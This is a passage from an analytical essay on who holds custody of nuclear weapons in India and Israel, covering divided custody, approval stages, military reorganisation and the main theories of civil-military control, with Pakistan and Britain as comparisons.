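Arceneaux's account of the split between pits and other parts comes from Narang's earlier work and applies "at least through the mid-2000s". Later statements are vaguer and do not fully agree. One is in *India's Nuclear Journey Post Kargil* (2019) by Prakash Menon (not Admiral Prakash), who was military adviser in the secretariat of India's National Security Council.

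| Date of the claim | Source | Who has the warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Arceneaux | Department of Atomic Energy has the pits, DRDO the other parts |
| 2012 | Koithara | Department of Atomic Energy and DRDO have the bombs and warheads |
| 2014 | Prakash | Atomic energy department, DRDO and SFC still have separate chains of command |
| 2017 | Joint doctrine, in Ramana and Borja | SFC "controls" all warheads and delivery systems, with scientists on its staff |
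| 2019 | Menon | Military, DRDO and atomic energy department are custodians of various components |

The 2017 statement looks like a transfer of custody to the military, but it may mean only that the SFC directs how others store and move the warheads. Menon wrote two years later and had worked inside the system, so his description deserves more weight. But he does not say which agency holds which component or whether the rule covers every weapon. In 2012, Koithara expected more of India's warheads to have non-removable cores. Warheads are also harder to keep apart from missiles that are sealed in canisters or carried on submarines. As of April 2026, according to The Week's *Who will control India's nuclear weapons after military theaterisation?*, the share of warheads already fitted to missiles or aircraft was a closely guarded secret. There is therefore good evidence that custody was divided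 in the mid-2000s, and it was probably still divided for part of the arsenal in 2019, but nobody outside the government can say how much of the arsenal remains under divided custody.

### Four approvals

India readies its weapons in four stages, and the prime minister's office must authorise each one. Arceneaux takes the list of stages from Koithara's book, so it describes the procedure in about 2012.

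The first stage is to arm the weapons, which under divided custody would mean bringing the pits to the other parts and joining them. In the second stage, the custodians disperse the armed weapons so that a single strike cannot destroy them all. In the third, called mating, crews fit the warheads to missiles or aircraft. The government does not release the weapons to military control until the fourth stage. A two-person rule applies throughout.

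The military thus gains control only after the warhead is on its missile. Between the third and fourth stages, soldiers operate a launcher carrying a complete weapon, but civilians still control the warhead. Scientists would presumably have to travel with it, and Prakash mentions scientists "embedded" in the chain of command. Because the parts are no longer separate at that point, the remaining safeguards are the code and the people around the launcher.

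A prime minister can stop after any stage or return to an earlier one. For example, he can disperse the weapons in a crisis and still withhold them from the SFC. But someone entitled to approve the next stage must be alive and reachable each time. India can tolerate the delay because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and so plans mainly to retaliate. Prakash says many Indian politicians believe that the certainty of retaliation deters an enemy, and that it matters little whether it takes hours or days. He thinks this assumes a lot, because crews would have to assemble and move warheads through a country that had just suffered a nuclear attack.

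### The admirals' complaint

Koithara calls India's way of managing its nuclear forces "seriously inadequate for the work it needs to do". He objects most to what he calls the troika of the atomic energy department, the DRDO and the armed forces. Sharing the work among them, he writes, "degrades both effectiveness and accountability". The armed forces would carry out almost all nuclear operations, yet in 2012 they had little influence on nuclear policy.

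He worries most about the move from peace to war. In the 1990s India kept a dozen or two bombs in the vaults of its main atomic research centre, and the people who kept them had little need to practise with the people who would deliver them. A larger force on mobile missiles would spread out over the country during an alert. Staff from three organisations would then have to work together under conditions few of them had experienced, and small mistakes would add up.

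Koithara therefore wants the military more closely involved, for safety as well as speed. He thinks Indian politicians confuse readiness, which is how quickly a weapon can fire, with operationalisation, by which he means training people and organisations to do their jobs in a war. More readiness can increase the danger. But a force can be well trained while its warheads stay in storage, and he expects such a force to make fewer errors when an alert comes. This is a good argument, and it does not require giving soldiers custody of the warheads in peacetime.

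Prakash writes that India's leaders deliberately left out any independent body that could examine the atomic energy department's plans or test its claims, and that the DRDO adopted the same model. With the armed forces also excluded, he says, it became "impossible to question overstated scientific claims" or to hold anyone responsible for delays, costs and poor performance.

A dispute over India's most powerful weapons illustrates the problem. The heads of the atomic energy establishment and the DRDO maintain that the 1998 tests enable India to build reliable fusion bombs, which are far more destructive than ordinary fission bombs. Several retired scientists, including a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, have argued that India cannot do so without more tests. The armed forces quietly raised doubts within a year of the 1998 tests. Koithara reports all this and adds that the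 top leadership bases its decisions mainly on information from the scientists themselves. The officers who would have to fire the weapons therefore have no independent way of learning what the weapons would do.

Both admirals have an interest in a larger role for the armed forces, which is a reason to discount their verdict. Their description of the arrangements is more reliable, because defenders of the system describe much the same division. The complaint also extends beyond nuclear weapons. *Political Abstention in War and the Influence of Nuclear Weapons* cites the scholar Anit Mukherjee, who finds that officials without expertise control India's military, and that the armed forces are shut out of policy but have considerable freedom in operations. He thinks this has made the forces less effective.

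Defenders of the system reply that it is partly meant to be inefficient, because an agency that cannot act without the others cannot misuse the weapons by itself. Menon, who is not hostile to the armed forces, calls the military and the two scientific bodies "mere custodians" who cannot act without political approval. He credits strict political control with preserving India's promise of no first use, and with its refusal to build small battlefield weapons after Pakistan announced its own in 2011. Saran similarly argued that strategic decisions must rest on democratic government. Prakash found that answer "anodyne", though he also thanked Saran for correcting misconceptions about the arsenal.

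Divided custody prevents the atomic energy department from launching a bomb, but it leaves the department's scientists unchecked in other ways. It does not show whether their bombs work, and it does not stop a laboratory director from selling designs, as A. Q. Khan did in Pakistan. India has had no known leak on that scale, probably more because of the people and export controls than because the parts are kept separate. Divided custody also does not protect against a reckless prime minister, because the prime minister approves every stage.

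Menon concedes that tight political control increases the risk of a decapitation strike, and he considers command and control the most vulnerable element of India's deterrent. He suggests underground shelters, trains and specially fitted aircraft for the leadership, and as many separate communication lines as possible.

### How the services gained a place

The SFC gave the armed forces their first permanent place in nuclear operations. But Menon writes that the atomic energy department and the DRDO had the most influence over the shape of the arsenal for a decade after the tests, and that the balance shifted only towards the end of the 2000s, when the SFC "came into its own".

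By 2013 the National Security Council's secretariat also had a Strategy Programme Staff, which collects intelligence on other nuclear powers, examines the quality of India's weapons and plans the force in ten-year cycles. Saran said that its members came from the three services, the scientific establishment and the foreign ministry. A year later, Prakash described only a few retired officers without proper titles, whose presence the government was reluctant to discuss. Saran also announced a Strategic Armament Safety Authority to review how India stores and transfers its weapons. It partly provides the independent check that Prakash wanted, but it answers to the Nuclear Command Authority and does not publish its findings.

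The staff does some of the work that the SPD does in Pakistan, but unlike the SPD, it belongs to a civilian secretariat and commands no troops.

The old fear of a single military chief lasted longer. Until the end of 2019, the senior officer in the nuclear chain was the chairman of the chiefs of staff committee, a post that the heads of the army, navy and air force held in turn while running their own services. Some held it for a month and others for a year and a half. Menon pointed out that in a war the chairman would be busy with his own service when the prime minister most needed him. An official review after the Kargil war had recommended a full-time chief, and another committee raised the matter in 2012. Prakash says civil servants blocked reform because they feared losing influence.

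Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in August 2019 that India would have a Chief of Defence Staff, and the cabinet approved the post that December. The Chief is the permanent chairman of the committee of service chiefs and advises the Nuclear Command Authority, but the cabinet gave him no command over the service chiefs. When the first Chief, General Bipin Rawat, died in a helicopter crash in December 2021, the government left the post empty for more than nine months, so it evidently did not consider a full-time military adviser indispensable.

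### Where the SFC fits among the theatre commands

The government is now considering a larger reorganisation, which Kathju (2026), in *India’s military revamp to counter China and Pakistan gathers pace*, describes as the biggest since independence. The army and air force each have seven regional commands and the navy has three. In a war with Pakistan or China, several of them would fight side by side with no single officer in charge. Business Standard's *Where's the theatre-command plan headed?* (2026) sets out the proposal to merge all seventeen into three theatres: a western one facing Pakistan, a northern one facing China, and a maritime one. Each theatre's four-star commander would have full command of the army, navy and air force units assigned to it. The service chiefs would recruit, train and equip the forces but no longer run operations.

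The SFC is not one of the seventeen, because it already belongs to all three services. The Week reported in April 2026 that its future status was unclear. It said India could make the SFC a theatre command, on a level with the other three, or raise it to the rank of a service, as China did with its missile forces when it reorganised its military in 2015. The Week also mentioned Pakistan's new four-star nuclear commander as a precedent.

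The SFC's commander was a three-star officer when Saran described the system in 2013, and The Week places him level with the vice chiefs of the services. Four-star theatre commanders would outrank him, which could put him at a disadvantage in a war if they wanted the same aircraft. According to Menon, India earmarks some of its dual-use aircraft and missiles for nuclear missions and gives those missions priority. If the squadrons with these aircraft belonged to the western theatre, its commander might have to give up some of his best aircraft just as the fighting became most dangerous.

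The air force has its own objections. Its chief, Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh, said in August that he accepted the idea of theatres but wanted gradual change, according to The Week's *Why IAF doesn't want India to rush theaterisation?* (2026). In October he opposed dividing fighter aircraft permanently among the theatres, according to The New Indian Express' *Theaterisation must mirror India's security reality* (2026). A central pool of fighters would make it easier to reserve some for nuclear use, though he does not seem to have made that argument.

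The plan also creates a vice chief of defence staff with operational authority. India would then have an officer who could direct forces of all three services, which its first leaders tried to avoid. Some of their caution remains, since each theatre would reportedly go to a different service and the post of Chief of Defence Staff is expected to rotate among the three. Pakistan's constitution, by contrast, reserves the nuclear command for the army.

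The cabinet has not yet decided. The defence secretary said on 23 October that the blueprint was ready, and Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026) reported that the Cabinet Committee on Security still had to approve it. In a speech at an annual summit on 16 November, the present Chief of Defence Staff, General N. S. Raja Subramani, called the theatres an operational imperative, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Theatre Commands an Operational Imperative* (2026). Webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026) reported that he expects the change to be well under way before the next summit.

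The important choice for the nuclear forces is whom the SFC's commander will obey. He now answers to both the national security adviser and the chiefs' committee. If the cabinet places him under the vice chief of defence staff, conventional and nuclear operations will have a common military superior for the first time. If he stays outside the theatres and under the adviser, India will keep the separate civilian channel it set up in 2003, and the theatre commanders will have to account in their war plans for nuclear weapons they do not control.

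## Israel: a secret civilian agency

Israel, like India, kept its nuclear weapons with civilians and away from the army, though its government has never confirmed this. Since the mid-1960s, Israeli leaders have repeated that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but they have declined to explain what "introduce" means. Because of this policy, known as opacity, the public has no official account of who holds the weapons.

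The account below mainly follows Avner Cohen's reconstruction, for which he interviewed many of the participants. In *Israel’s NC3 Profile*, Cohen (2019) calls his sketch limited and "at times tentative and somewhat speculative". For several important claims, he cites only "personal knowledge" in the footnotes. *Governance and Political Control in the Israeli Nuclear System*, which Cohen wrote in Hebrew for an Israeli army journal, attributes many statements to "foreign publications". Israel's military censor commonly adds such phrases to anything about the country's nuclear weapons, so they don't reliably indicate how sure Cohen is.

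### Ben-Gurion's private project

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, wanted a bomb as insurance against a second Holocaust. In June 1952 he secretly founded the Israel Atomic Energy Commission under his scientific adviser, the chemist Ernst David Bergmann. The public did not learn of the commission until 1954, according to NTI's *Israel Atomic Energy Commission*. Most of its members were eminent scientists, which made it look like an academic body, but its laboratory was in effect a branch of the defence ministry.

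Ben-Gurion was both prime minister and minister of defence, and he did not keep the two jobs separate. In 1954 Moshe Sharett, who had replaced him as prime minister, asked who had the last word on nuclear matters. Ben-Gurion replied that he found it hard to say, because he had not asked himself whether he was acting as prime minister or as minister of defence when he set up the commission.

The project became serious after Ben-Gurion returned to office in 1955 and gave it to Shimon Peres, the young director-general of the defence ministry. Peres found a supplier in France, and by the end of the decade builders were working on a reactor near the desert town of Dimona. To keep the project out of the state budget, the two men secretly raised money from wealthy Jews abroad. Peres later wrote that they raised more than $40 million, half the cost of the reactor. Critics put the whole cost at $300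 million, and Cohen doubts that anyone will ever establish the true figure.

Ben-Gurion told a few senior ministers about Dimona, probably in vague terms, but never asked his cabinet for a mandate to build a weapon. Peres told Cohen that he reported on Dimona to Ben-Gurion alone, and that he told him exactly what a prime minister needed to know. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, heard even less. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program confronts a new reality* (2026) recounts that American diplomats noticed the building site from a helicopter early in 1960. That December Ben-Gurion told the Knesset that Israel was building a 24-megawatt research reactor for peaceful purposes. In his chapter on Israel in Born, Gill and Hänggi's *Governing the Bomb* (2010), Cohen calls this the only public statement of fact that an Israeli prime minister had ever made about the site.

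Around 1962, a committee of seven senior Knesset members began approving the project's budget. Officials briefed them in secret and did not let them take notes, and most of them knew little about defence. Cohen thinks Ben-Gurion created the committee to protect the secret, since the law required some kind of parliamentary approval.

The army as an institution had no part in this. Ben-Gurion confided in the chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, and in a few other generals whom Peres considered friendly, but dealt with them as individuals. Cohen thinks Ben-Gurion's reasons were at least as practical as they were principled. Separate funding kept the reactor from competing with tanks for money. Some senior officers distrusted Peres, who had never worn a uniform, and might have fought the project if given a say. Ben-Gurion also seems to have believed that a scientific project under the prime minister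 was not the army's business. Cohen's account does not include fear of the army's political power among the reasons, though such fear helped keep India's soldiers away from the bomb.

### The conference of 1962

With Dimona nearly built, Ben-Gurion had to consider what it was for. In the summer of 1962 he held a small closed conference of political leaders with experience in security. Peres and Dayan argued that Israel could not keep up with the Arab states in conventional weapons for long, and that it should reorganise its army around an open nuclear deterrent. Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, who led a smaller party, replied that Israel's nuclear monopoly would not last, and that once its enemies had bombs too, a country as small as Israel would be in mortal danger. They wanted a fast conventional army with strong armoured and air forces.

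Ben-Gurion let work at Dimona continue but refused to give it more money, and authorised a new armoured brigade. He also approved a missile project with the French firm Dassault. Plans to turn the army into a nuclear force went no further. According to published accounts that Cohen cites, Ben-Gurion also vetoed a nuclear test that Peres had wanted.

Cohen traces civilian custody back to this meeting. He reasons that if the army was to stay conventional, the bomb could not become one of its weapons. It would be a national insurance policy, controlled by the prime minister and looked after by civilians. But in his account the participants argued about money and doctrine, and custody does not seem to have come up. He describes Ben-Gurion's decision as a pragmatic compromise whose consequences took another decade, with two wars, to become settled practice. One of the main witnesses, Arnan Azaryahu,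 was an aide to Galili, whose side thought it had won. The meeting probably explains why the army did not receive nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but it explains the later storage rules less well.

### The Minhal

Peres ran the project by dividing the work among separate groups. Dimona produced the fissile material, while RAFAEL, the state weapons developer, worked on the rest of the device. At one point three academic groups were studying the same physics problem without knowing of one another. The separation protected the secret, but the work still had to be combined into one bomb, and Peres spent much of his time settling quarrels over budgets and powers.

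He left the ministry in 1965. In the spring of 1966 Levi Eshkol, by then both prime minister and minister of defence, announced that he was reviving the Atomic Energy Commission, with himself as chairman and the scientist Israel Dostrovsky as director-general. He did not announce that Dostrovsky would also head a new organisation, the Minhal Madai, or scientific directorate. Israelis could read about the commission in the government yearbook, but the Minhal took over Dimona and the relevant units of RAFAEL and ran the whole weapons project.

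The founding documents are still classified. As Cohen understands them, they made the prime minister the final authority on all nuclear policy but placed the Minhal inside the defence ministry, which supplied its money, security and logistics. This arrangement made the cost easier to hide, because the commission's small budget appeared under the prime minister's office while the large sums were in the secret part of the defence budget. Eshkol's deputy at the ministry, Zvi Dinstein, supervised Dostrovsky day to day.

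The reform put the pits and the other parts of the bomb under one director, whereas India kept them in separate agencies. The Minhal had no means of delivery, because the aircraft and missiles belonged to the air force.

The arrangement lasted little more than a year, because it depended on one man being both prime minister and minister of defence. On 2 June 1967, in the crisis before the Six-Day War, political pressure forced Eshkol to give the defence ministry to Dayan. Within hours Dayan had dismissed Dinstein and passed his powers to Tzvi Zur, a former chief of staff. Eshkol remained the formal head of Israel's nuclear programme, but its day-to-day supervisor now worked for Dayan. The change came just after the Minhal had assembled its first explosive devices.

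Galili and Yigael Yadin, another former chief of staff, hurriedly wrote a two-paragraph paper. The first paragraph apparently barred the defence minister from using unconventional weapons without the prime minister's approval. The second listed the defence officials the prime minister could summon directly. The paper did not specify who would run the Minhal.

After the war Eshkol asked Galili for a more complete set of rules. Insiders called the result "the constitution". It was finished after Golda Meir became prime minister in 1969, and it set out which decisions the defence minister could take alone, which needed the prime minister, and which had to go to the cabinet or a committee of ministers. The prime minister and defence minister then exchanged signed letters. Cohen believes that the letters required both ministers to agree before anyone could activate a nuclear weapon, and that they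 were probably the first Israeli document to deal directly with that authority. Nobody has published the letters. Later governments amended the rules several times.

### How a promise became a storage rule

In November 1968 Israel was negotiating to buy Phantom jets from the United States. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what Israel was promising when it said it would not "introduce" nuclear weapons. Rabin answered that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. Warnke thought that a country with all the components had a nuclear weapon, whether or not it had put them together. Israel got the aircraft without accepting Warnke's view.

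On 26 September 1969 Meir met President Richard Nixon alone in the White House. They seem to have signed nothing, and historians have inferred the outcome from what followed. Meir probably admitted that Israel had the weapon. Nixon agreed to tolerate it as long as Israel neither tested nor declared it, and American scientists stopped visiting Dimona.

Meir and Dayan then asked a committee under Zur, which included Dostrovsky, to work out what the promise meant for the people who looked after the weapons. The committee took it to mean that Israel should keep its weapons unassembled, with the pits in one place and the aircraft and missiles in another, so that bringing them together would take time. By Cohen's account, only civilian employees of the Minhal had custody of the nuclear parts, which included guarding and servicing them.

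Under Shalheveth Freier, who succeeded Dostrovsky, the Minhal completed a secret site where its staff could store, service and assemble the nuclear parts. The air force, which had a new missile base, modified a few Mirage jets and trained pilots to fly them. A joint unit linked the Minhal and the air force.

The storage rule was stricter than Rabin's definition, which excluded only tests and declarations. It would not have satisfied Warnke, who counted unassembled parts as a weapon, but it let Israeli officials tell themselves, with some literal truth, that Israel had no finished nuclear weapons. Although the rule was adopted to keep a promise to Washington, it also strengthened civilian control. Neither organisation could act alone, because the Minhal could not deliver a bomb and the air force did not have one.

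The evidence for civilian custody is weaker than much writing about Israel suggests. In his 2010 chapter for Born and colleagues, Cohen wrote that civilian custody "is presumed", and cited the American journalist Seymour Hersh. In 2019 he stated the original allocation as a fact. For the committee's work he cited personal knowledge and an interview that Zur gave to an Israeli archive. He may well have learned more in the meantime, but readers cannot check it. An officer who worked with the Minhal during the 1967 alert gave Cohen the impression that the army never had custody of the nuclear parts, but was vague about it.

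Koithara, the Indian admiral, disagrees with this account. In 2012 he wrote that India was the only nuclear-armed state whose technical establishment played a direct role in managing the weapons, and he named Israel among the countries where the armed forces manage them under political supervision. If Cohen is right, this was wrong for much of Israel's nuclear history, because the Minhal's heads were scientists and its staff stored and serviced the pits. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as managing the weapons, since Israel's air force operated the aircraft and missiles and Koithara may have had that in mind. But keeping the pits would ordinarily count as a direct role too.

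Cohen is the better guide to who holds Israel's weapons, at least for the years before 2011. He has studied Israel for decades and has spoken to the people who ran the system. Koithara's book is about India, and he offers no evidence for his claim about Israel's custodians. His argument that India should bring its system into line with everyone else's is also stronger if India is the only exception.

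### The army comes closer

Cohen reports that Israel is believed to have fitted its warheads with permissive action links, or coded locks, in the 1980s and 1990s. He does not say who has the codes. While civilians keep the pits in a vault, the locks are a second barrier against theft. They matter more once a complete weapon leaves for an air base, because the civilian custodians may then be unable to stop its use.

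After the Gulf War of 1991, the defence minister, Moshe Arens, set up a secret office in his ministry, the Directorate for Special Means ("special means" is a euphemism for nuclear weapons). He and his director-general, David Ivry, had apparently concluded that the division between civilian and military assets had become too rigid. According to Arens, the new chief of staff, Ehud Barak, threatened to resign unless the directorate answered to him. Arens refused to put it under military command, and they compromised on a joint office of the ministry and the army. Its head is formally a civilian but has always been a retired general, and his deputy is a serving brigadier general.

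The Minhal disappeared while Shaul Horev headed the Atomic Energy Commission, from 2007 to 2015. A brief notice on the commission's website in February 2011 said the government had updated the commission's structure, confirmed the prime minister's responsibility for nuclear matters and regulated the commission's relations with other ministries. The notice is no longer on the site.

Cohen has given two accounts of the reform. In 2019 he wrote that the commission was now the only body overseeing Israel's nuclear affairs. In the Hebrew article he says that some of the Minhal's powers went to the commission and others to the Directorate for Special Means and the chief of staff. If the second account is right, the reform gave the head of the army some powers that a civilian agency used to have. Cohen doesn't say in either account whether the transferred powers included custody.

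| Period | Civilian body in charge | Political control | The army's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–66 | Defence ministry officials, behind the Atomic Energy Commission | Mostly one man as prime minister and defence minister | None as an institution |
| 1966 to about 2011 | The Minhal, behind the commission | Prime minister in charge, defence ministry overseeing daily work | Aircraft and missiles, and from 1991 a share in the Directorate for Special Means |
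| Since about 2011 | Atomic Energy Commission | Prime minister in charge, defence minister sharing key decisions | Aircraft, missiles and perhaps some of the Minhal's former powers |

In 2019 Cohen wrote that no outsider knows whether the old separation still holds, particularly since Israel acquired submarines that may carry nuclear missiles. In the Hebrew article he makes an informed guess that the separation survives.

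### Who has to agree

Hersh made the most detailed claim about who must authorise the use of Israel's nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1991 that at one stage nobody could arm or fire one without the approval of the prime minister, the defence minister and the army's chief of staff, and that the approval of the head of the air force was later required too. If so, two serving officers could each block the elected government from using the weapons. According to Cohen, nobody has corroborated Hersh's account.

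Better evidence came from Barak, who had been chief of staff and later both prime minister and defence minister. In a podcast for the newspaper *Haaretz* in March 2019, he said that for decades two people, normally the prime minister and the defence minister, had taken every significant decision about Israel's "strategic" systems. If one person holds both offices, the second has to be another minister who knows the systems.

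Barak gave the example of Peres, who became prime minister when an assassin killed Rabin in November 1995 and decided to be defence minister as well. Peres and the attorney general looked for a minister who understood the strategic systems, and found only Barak. From then on, Barak said, Peres could take no such decision without coordinating it with him. When Barak later held both offices, he appointed David Levy to the same role.

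This is the most direct statement about the system by anyone who has headed it, but it leaves several things unclear. Barak was criticising Benjamin Netanyahu, a political rival, for agreeing to Germany's sale of submarines to Egypt without telling the defence minister. He did not say that the rule covers an order to fire. Cohen infers that it does from the general wording and from the older letters between the two ministers. It is also unclear whether the second person must consent or only be consulted. Barak spoke of decisions taken by two people, but his account of 1995 mentions consultation and coordination. If his complaint about Netanyahu was justified, a prime minister had already ignored the rule on a lesser matter.

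Israel's rule restrains its prime minister more than an American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. But the prime minister can also try to replace a defence minister who disagrees with him. In March 2023 Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, for criticising the government's plans for the courts, as speakers at a Chatham House event with Barak discussed the next day. He took Gallant back about two weeks later, after large protests. Their dispute was not about nuclear weapons, but a prime minister could dismiss a defence minister over those too.

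### Control without public scrutiny

If Cohen is right, Israel's nuclear weapons have been under firm civilian control for most of their history. He doubts they have ever been under full democratic control, which would require citizens and their representatives to know enough to object.

The censor enforces part of this secrecy. In 2010, according to Cohen's chapter for Born and colleagues, Israeli newspapers could not write that their country had "nuclear weapons" but could refer to its "nuclear option" or even its "doomsday weapons". The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the censor may suppress only what is nearly certain to harm national security. The phrase "nuclear weapons" seems unlikely to meet that standard, since the world already assumes that Israel has them. Yet by 2010 no Israeli news organisation had challenged the rule in court. Cohen attributes this more to a taboo than to the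 law. In surveys, most Israelis support opacity, and he thinks they would rather not know the details.

Some officials do inspect the nuclear complex. A Knesset subcommittee, whose name was secret, appears to deal only with the complex, and its members say they receive regular briefings. But the Knesset has few expert staff and depends on the officials it is supposed to oversee. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, has kept staff permanently at Dimona since the 1990s. His office publishes none of its nuclear findings and withholds some even from the Knesset. Freier set up panels of retired insiders to review the agency's work, partly because he was uneasy that no law governed it. Outsiders cannot tell whether these bodies do their work well.

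In 2016 a group of citizens, including Cohen, asked the High Court to require a law defining the Atomic Energy Commission's powers. The state replied that the government's general authority was enough, and that legislation could damage opacity. The judges heard much of the state's case in closed session, without the petitioners. In September 2017 they dismissed the petition, saying that the need for a law was an important question, but one for parliament and public debate. Israel still has no law comparable to Pakistan's National Command Authority Act.

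Defenders of opacity say it has served the country well. Israel cannot easily justify a regional monopoly in public, and an open debate would make it harder for the United States to ignore its arsenal. This is a serious argument for silence about what weapons Israel has, but a weaker one for leaving the commission without a law, since a statute could specify who appoints its head and who inspects its work without mentioning weapons.

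Secrecy may also have weakened the prime minister. According to Cohen's reconstruction, Israel became a full nuclear power in 1968 and 1969 without anyone deciding that it should. Eshkol was ill and did not want to put the question to his cabinet. Defence ministry officials continued the work, and no committee, law or newspaper could force a decision. Civilians had custody of the weapons throughout, but the elected leader had lost much of his control over those civilians.

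The constitutional crisis of 2023 exposed another weakness. On 4 January, the justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a sweeping plan for the judiciary that critics said would subordinate the Supreme Court to whichever coalition had a majority in parliament. Verfassungsblog's *The Judicial Overhaul Post October 7* (2025) argues that the government continued to pursue the plan under cover of the war that began in October 2023. Ze'ev Snir, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, was among the members of the security establishment who signed letters urging Netanyahu to stop.

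Snir worried mainly about the United States. In an interview that Ludovica Castelli discusses for the Stimson Center, he said that Israel would not survive without American support, and he meant in particular support for its undeclared arsenal. He recalled that in 2015 Arab states sought a resolution requiring the International Atomic Energy Agency to report on Israel's nuclear programme, and that it failed only because the Americans worked hard against it. Washington has tolerated the arsenal partly because it regards Israel as a fellow democracy, and might stop tolerating it if Israel weakened its courts.

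The overhaul also matters for control inside Israel, though Snir did not dwell on this. The rules on nuclear decisions are secret letters and procedures, so they depend on people whom a prime minister cannot simply ignore. The attorney general's office took part in the reform of about 2011, and according to Barak, the attorney general helped find the second minister in 1995. A government that made its legal advisers more obedient would weaken one of the few checks on whether a prime minister follows those rules.

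American tolerance is now under strain for other reasons. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports growing pressure in Washington to end the ambiguity, including calls for transparency from members of Congress. On 24 November 2026, ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* reported that the Dimona reactor was nearing the end of its life and that a new round structure of similar diameter had appeared at the site that year. Like most such news in Israel, the report relied on foreign experts. If the United States stopped honouring the 1969 understanding, Israel would lose its diplomatic reason for keeping the pits apart from the aircraft and missiles, and the separation would depend on how much its leaders still valued civilian custody for its own sake.

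## The view that domestic politics decides

Pakistan is the only one of the three countries that generals have ruled, and the only one whose army holds the nuclear weapons. This is the simplest reason to think that domestic politics decides who gets custody. The idea has three versions, which lead to different conclusions about particular countries. According to the regime-type argument, ruling generals keep nuclear weapons for themselves, while elected governments keep them away from generals. The political scientist Peter Feaver proposed that custody depends on how far leaders can trust the army, whatever the form of government. According to the founding-choices argument, whoever builds the first bomb sets habits that later governments inherit.

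### Elected governments and ruling generals

The regime-type argument is that leaders decide who holds the bomb out of self-interest. A general who runs the country has no reason to give it to an organisation he does not command, while an elected leader has good reason to keep it from the generals, who may one day try to take power. The broad record of the three countries fits this argument. India and Israel have had elected governments throughout their nuclear histories, and in both, as far as outsiders can tell, civilian agencies kept the pits for decades. In Pakistan, General Zia gained control of the programme by overthrowing the prime minister.

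The dates in Pakistan fit this view less well. Elected prime ministers governed from the end of 1988 until the coup of 1999, yet the army's hold on the programme grew stronger in those years. The handover to the army chief in 1993 and the creation of the SPD both happened in that period. Civilians also did not recover the warheads when elected government returned in 2008. If the type of government decided custody, civilians should have recovered the weapons at least once.

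A defender could reply that these governments were democratic only in form, because the army could remove them. That is probably true, but then the balance of power between politicians and soldiers explains who has the weapons, and elections explain little by themselves. China's Communist Party faces no competitive elections, yet for decades it stored warheads away from its missile troops. A ruling party can have the same reason as an elected prime minister to keep nuclear weapons from an army that might turn against it.

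### The British exception

Britain is a harder case for the regime-type argument, because it is a long-established democracy that gave its armed forces complete weapons. Arceneaux traces the decision to 1948, four years before Britain first tested a bomb, when the government asked the chiefs of staff to study how the forces would incorporate nuclear weapons. The chiefs set up the Herod Committee, a group made up entirely of senior officers under the vice chief of the air staff, Sir Ralph Cochrane. On the military's advice, the government gave the Royal Air Force custody of every component.

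Britain's air force stored the pits and the bomb casings in separate compounds, and kept the pits in locked containers. This resembles India's method of keeping the parts of a bomb separate, but in Britain a single service controlled both compounds. The bombs had no electronic locks.

British officers also gained the ability to use the weapons. In 1954 the chiefs of staff told Bomber Command that it could mobilise its nuclear aircraft before civilians had authorised their use. The chief of the air staff could then send the bombers to attack, or to a holding area to wait for instructions. In the early 1960s the chiefs worried that the political procedure for ordering a launch was unclear, and asked for a review. The review confirmed that the decision belonged to the prime minister, but left the forces able to act if political command failed. When submarines took over from the bombers in 1969,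 the navy received the same freedom. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence argued that coded locks were not relevant aboard submarines, because many people have to act together to launch a missile.

India inherited its parliamentary system and many of its army's traditions from Britain, but Britain gave its military custody of nuclear weapons and India did not. Democracy therefore cannot explain India's choice. The other half of the argument, that ruling armies keep the weapons, fits the evidence better, but Pakistan is the only country considered here where the army has ruled.

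### Feaver's hypothesis

British leaders trusted their officers, and in Feaver's hypothesis that trust is the deciding factor. Feaver (1992/93) noted in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* that reliable data on the new nuclear countries were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles and hoped others would test the result.

Feaver called relations between politicians and soldiers stable where the military is a strong institution that largely runs its own affairs but stays out of politics. He called them volatile where the army has a history of coups, or where leaders have used extraordinary measures to control the forces and so politicised them. Where relations are stable, leaders can give nuclear weapons to officers they expect to obey, which makes the arsenal harder for an enemy to disable. Leaders in volatile conditions keep tight control of the weapons, because having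 them would make a domestic rival much more dangerous.

*Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) tests the hypothesis on India and Pakistan. Nobody has attempted a coup in India since independence. The most likely time for one was after China defeated India in the war of 1962. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru and his defence minister, Krishna Menon, had been closely involved in the military planning. Many people blamed them for the army's humiliation, and Menon resigned, but the army did not move against the government. By this measure India is very stable, so the hypothesis predicts that its leaders would delegate control of the nuclear weapons. They kept the weapons under tight civilian control instead.

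Arceneaux found that Pakistan also did the opposite of what this view predicts. The country has had four coups, so its leaders should have kept tight control of the weapons. He instead classed it as strongly delegative, citing its forces' ability to assemble weapons quickly, its weak coded locks, and reports that field commanders received authority to fire during crises.

The failure in India damages Feaver's framework more than the Pakistani case does. Feaver's second proposition is that leaders also delegate when they fear an enemy could destroy the arsenal before they can use it. In Pakistan the two propositions conflict, because the risk of coups is a reason to keep central control and a powerful neighbour is a reason to delegate. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) quotes Narang's question about which factor wins in such cases, and under what circumstances. Feaver's framework does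 not provide an answer, so the Pakistani case cannot refute the framework as a whole. India has both China and Pakistan as neighbours, so both propositions favour delegation there, but it did not happen.

Arceneaux also revised his view of Pakistan and now classes it as conditional, with tight control only in peacetime. On that reading, Feaver's hypothesis is about half right for Pakistan, and more than half right if "leaders" can include generals. Arceneaux concedes that the usual terms assume civilians decide whether to keep control or delegate it, although soldiers ruled Pakistan for much of its nuclear history. The SPD's control is tight in peacetime, but it consists of the army's leadership controlling its own regiments.

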